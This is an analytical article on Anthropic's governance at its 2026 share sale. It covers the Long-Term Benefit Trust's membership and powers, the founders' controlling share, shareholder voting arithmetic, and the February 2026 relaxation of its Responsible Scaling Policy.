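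Anthropic also has far more cash than it needs in the short term. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. OpenAI's board was in a much weaker position when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, because the company depended on Microsoft's money and computing. But Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $900 billion over the longer term, so it will need rapid growth or new investors, who could attach conditions.

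### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic published its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

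The filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, an early trustee with a career in AI safety, left in 2024.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Anthropic announced, for instance, that the trust had appointed Bernanke. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Investors have no part in the choice, but the trustees must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board in advance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. The advance notice lets a founder object before an appointment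 is final, but it does not provide a veto.

Another trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trustees as independent of management and investors. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But if trustees can move into senior posts at the company, some may hesitate to antagonise its executives. A rule requiring trustees to wait a few years before taking such posts would reduce that risk.

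### What the trust can and cannot decide

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and the company must warn it before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

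Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, went further and reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Both descriptions may be accurate if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

Suppose the trustees think Anthropic is about to release a model too soon. They can urge their directors to vote for a delay and replace those who refuse, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they can't order a delay themselves. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the trustees can't dictate their votes. Replacing directors would take time, and the model might be released by then.

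Four of the board's seven seats belong to the trust, but Zinner notes that one of those four appointments needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

### Working through a shareholder vote

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action and lobbies for rules that some investors dislike. Shareholders could reasonably worry about the cost to them. The filing warns of a political backlash, and the dispute with the Pentagon had already shown that a quarrel with the government could be expensive.

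If a shareholder proposed a resolution to end Anthropic's policy advocacy and it won every Class A vote, it would still fail with 49.9% of the total, because the founders' single share carries the other 50.1%. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the filing that public shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote.

Outsiders have even less than 49.9% of the general vote, because the founders own Class A shares too. The founders have about 240 million each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund, which implies that the company has about 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold a third of these without votes, which leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 15% of those, which adds some 7 percentage points to their 50.1% and leaves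 everyone else with only about 42% of the general vote. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also casts the votes of two charities that own shares.

If the founders can't agree, the company that holds their share splits its 50.1% in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour the resolution, the company also casts 60% of the founders' share for it, and the resolution passes.

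A deadlock of this kind is unlikely for now, because if all seven founders vote yes or no, one side must have at least four votes. A deadlock becomes more likely if some founders abstain, if an even number of them remain, or if they have to choose among several candidates for a board seat.

The founders' share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then have the whole general vote. Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. With three founders left, any two could decide how to cast 50.1% of the vote.

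| Situation | The resolution | Three directors elected by general vote | Four directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most founders oppose it | Fails | The founders decide | No change |
| The founders deadlock | Passes if most Class A votes favour it | Class A votes decide | No change |
| The founders' share has lapsed | Passes if most Class A votes favour it | Class A votes decide, but directors serve staggered three-year terms | The trust still elects them, also for staggered terms |

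Staggered terms would slow any investor trying to change the board after the founders were gone. KSL reports that Anthropic would divide its directors into three groups of similar size. If each group contained one of the three general seats, shareholders would need three annual elections to replace them all, and the trust would still elect most of the board.

Passing the resolution might not end the advocacy either. Under Delaware law, a company's board manages its business, so shareholder resolutions about business decisions are usually only advisory. An investor would need to persuade the directors, and the trust chose most of them.

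Investors had slightly more formal power before the share sale. Holders of voting preferred stock, the type that venture capital firms usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Ordinary shareholders used to fill two seats. The general vote now fills three, so the founders control the seat that investors once controlled.

### Whether shareholders could override the trust before the sale

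When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic did not publish the required percentages.

Reports have since put the threshold at 85%, but the source of this figure is unclear, and it was not in Anthropic's 2023 announcement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) reviewed the charter in force before the share sale and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Under that charter, turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders.

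The writer concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was secret at the time. The 85% figure would then have to come from that agreement, from another private contract or from someone who knew the terms. Until someone finds it in a contract, the figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

If the threshold was 85% and the rule counted all voting shares, holders of just over 15% could have blocked an override. The founders probably held about that much between them, so investors would have needed the support of at least some founders, along with nearly everyone else. A rule that excluded the founders' shares would have made the trust much easier to override.

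### Whether founders and employees can overrule it now

Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its October filing, according to Rijo. Mowshowitz went through the filing and concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust.

This is plausible, but the description of the shares at the front of the filing does not establish it. Anthropic says there only that Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. If one of them is the trust's right to elect directors, then removing that right could require the consent of both founders and employees, which would fit Mowshowitz's reading. But employees might instead vote only on other parts of the structure, or be able to block changes but not make them. Which is correct depends on the terms of the trust agreement and the charter.

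Outside investors gain little under any of these readings. They cannot win a majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority. The title of Gioino's article describes Anthropic's safety mission as one that Wall Street can veto. Whatever the old agreement allowed, public shareholders could now veto the mission on their own only if some rule excluded the founders' votes from the count.

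Mowshowitz's reading matters more for the trust's relationship with the founders. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while employees allow it. Employees might protect the trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also own stock that pays them if the company grows. OpenAI's staff had a large share sale at stake when they sided with Altman against the board in 2023.

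Rijo found that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. This stops competitors from gaining influence over Anthropic by hiring its staff. An employee who leaves for another lab in protest also loses the right to vote on whatever caused the protest.

The trust's share could in theory end up with someone who does not care about the mission. Anthropic has planned for this, and KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the law does not specify how much weight directors must give the mission, so a board chosen by that person could legally give it much less.

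### Early doubts about the trust

In 2024, critics on LessWrong argued that the trust might be powerless because stockholders could override it on terms outsiders couldn't read, and Amazon and Google owned a lot of stock. A later analysis of the charter answered part of this criticism. Anthropic could not use the charter to remove the trust's rights while the Class T stock existed, and only the trust could decide to convert that stock. Amazon's and Google's shares also carried no votes, so they would have counted towards an override only if the private agreements counted ownership instead of votes. The secrecy remained a fair complaint until October 2026.

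The trust has since appointed directors including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official, because the other seats are accounted for. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust's appointees have a direct role in overseeing safety.

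But directors chosen by the trust have seldom been a majority. The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, and it filled the fourth seat when Narasimhan joined on 14 April. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops complained about the delay. The trust's directors therefore outnumbered the others for only a few weeks in that period.

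The empty seat mattered because it left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, so the board could split evenly, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. In a dispute with the trust's directors, Dario Amodei could have had the casting vote as long as he had no conflict of interest. The trustees were partly responsible for this weakness, because they could have filled the seat at any time.

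No one has reported that the trust has removed a director or that its directors have outvoted the founders. The trust comments publicly on the company's work, and the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) closes with a commentary from it. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did for two decades, or they may rarely disagree with management. The public record does not show whether the trust agrees with the founders or defers to them.

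### The safety policy change of February 2026

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had required Anthropic to stop training or releasing models that reached a certain level of danger until it had the protections specified for that level.

The new version dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. It separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also added regular public reports on its models' risks and a published list of safety goals. These make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but it does not have to halt anything if it misses a goal.

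Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that its tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security standards.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic gave this one up as its models were getting closer to the levels of danger that might have triggered it.

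Under the policy, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so the trustees could advise but not veto. Narasimhan had not yet joined, so directors chosen by the trust held at most three seats. Those directors could still have opposed the change, and the trustees could have criticised it publicly or replaced directors who voted for it. Nobody has reported that any of this happened. The trustees may have found Kaplan's argument convincing, since having no financial stake does not commit them to the strictest possible policy.

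No investor is known to have asked for the change either. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month, and its leaders could guess how investors would react if it stopped training new models. Investors can influence a company this way without demanding anything. But the founders had their own reasons to keep training models. They believed that a safety-minded lab should stay among the leading labs, and they owned a great deal of stock.

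Pentagon pressure doesn't explain the change well either. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy came out, but he wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were in a separate set of rules. Anthropic's leaders kept those limits that week despite the government's explicit threat, and no outsider is known to have challenged the commitment they gave up.

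The October filing repeated the reasoning behind the February change. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also found that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A promise to stop even if rivals continued would have been hard to reconcile with that plan.

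Anthropic's structure therefore did nothing visible to stop its founders from relaxing a safety rule. The trust is the only part of that structure that could restrain them, and it works slowly, through directors it cannot instruct. The share classes restrain investors far more effectively, including those who want more caution. If a shareholder who wanted a pause, as Jaan Tallinn does, proposed a resolution to restore the old promise, the founders could defeat it with the same 50.1% that protects the company's policy advocacy.
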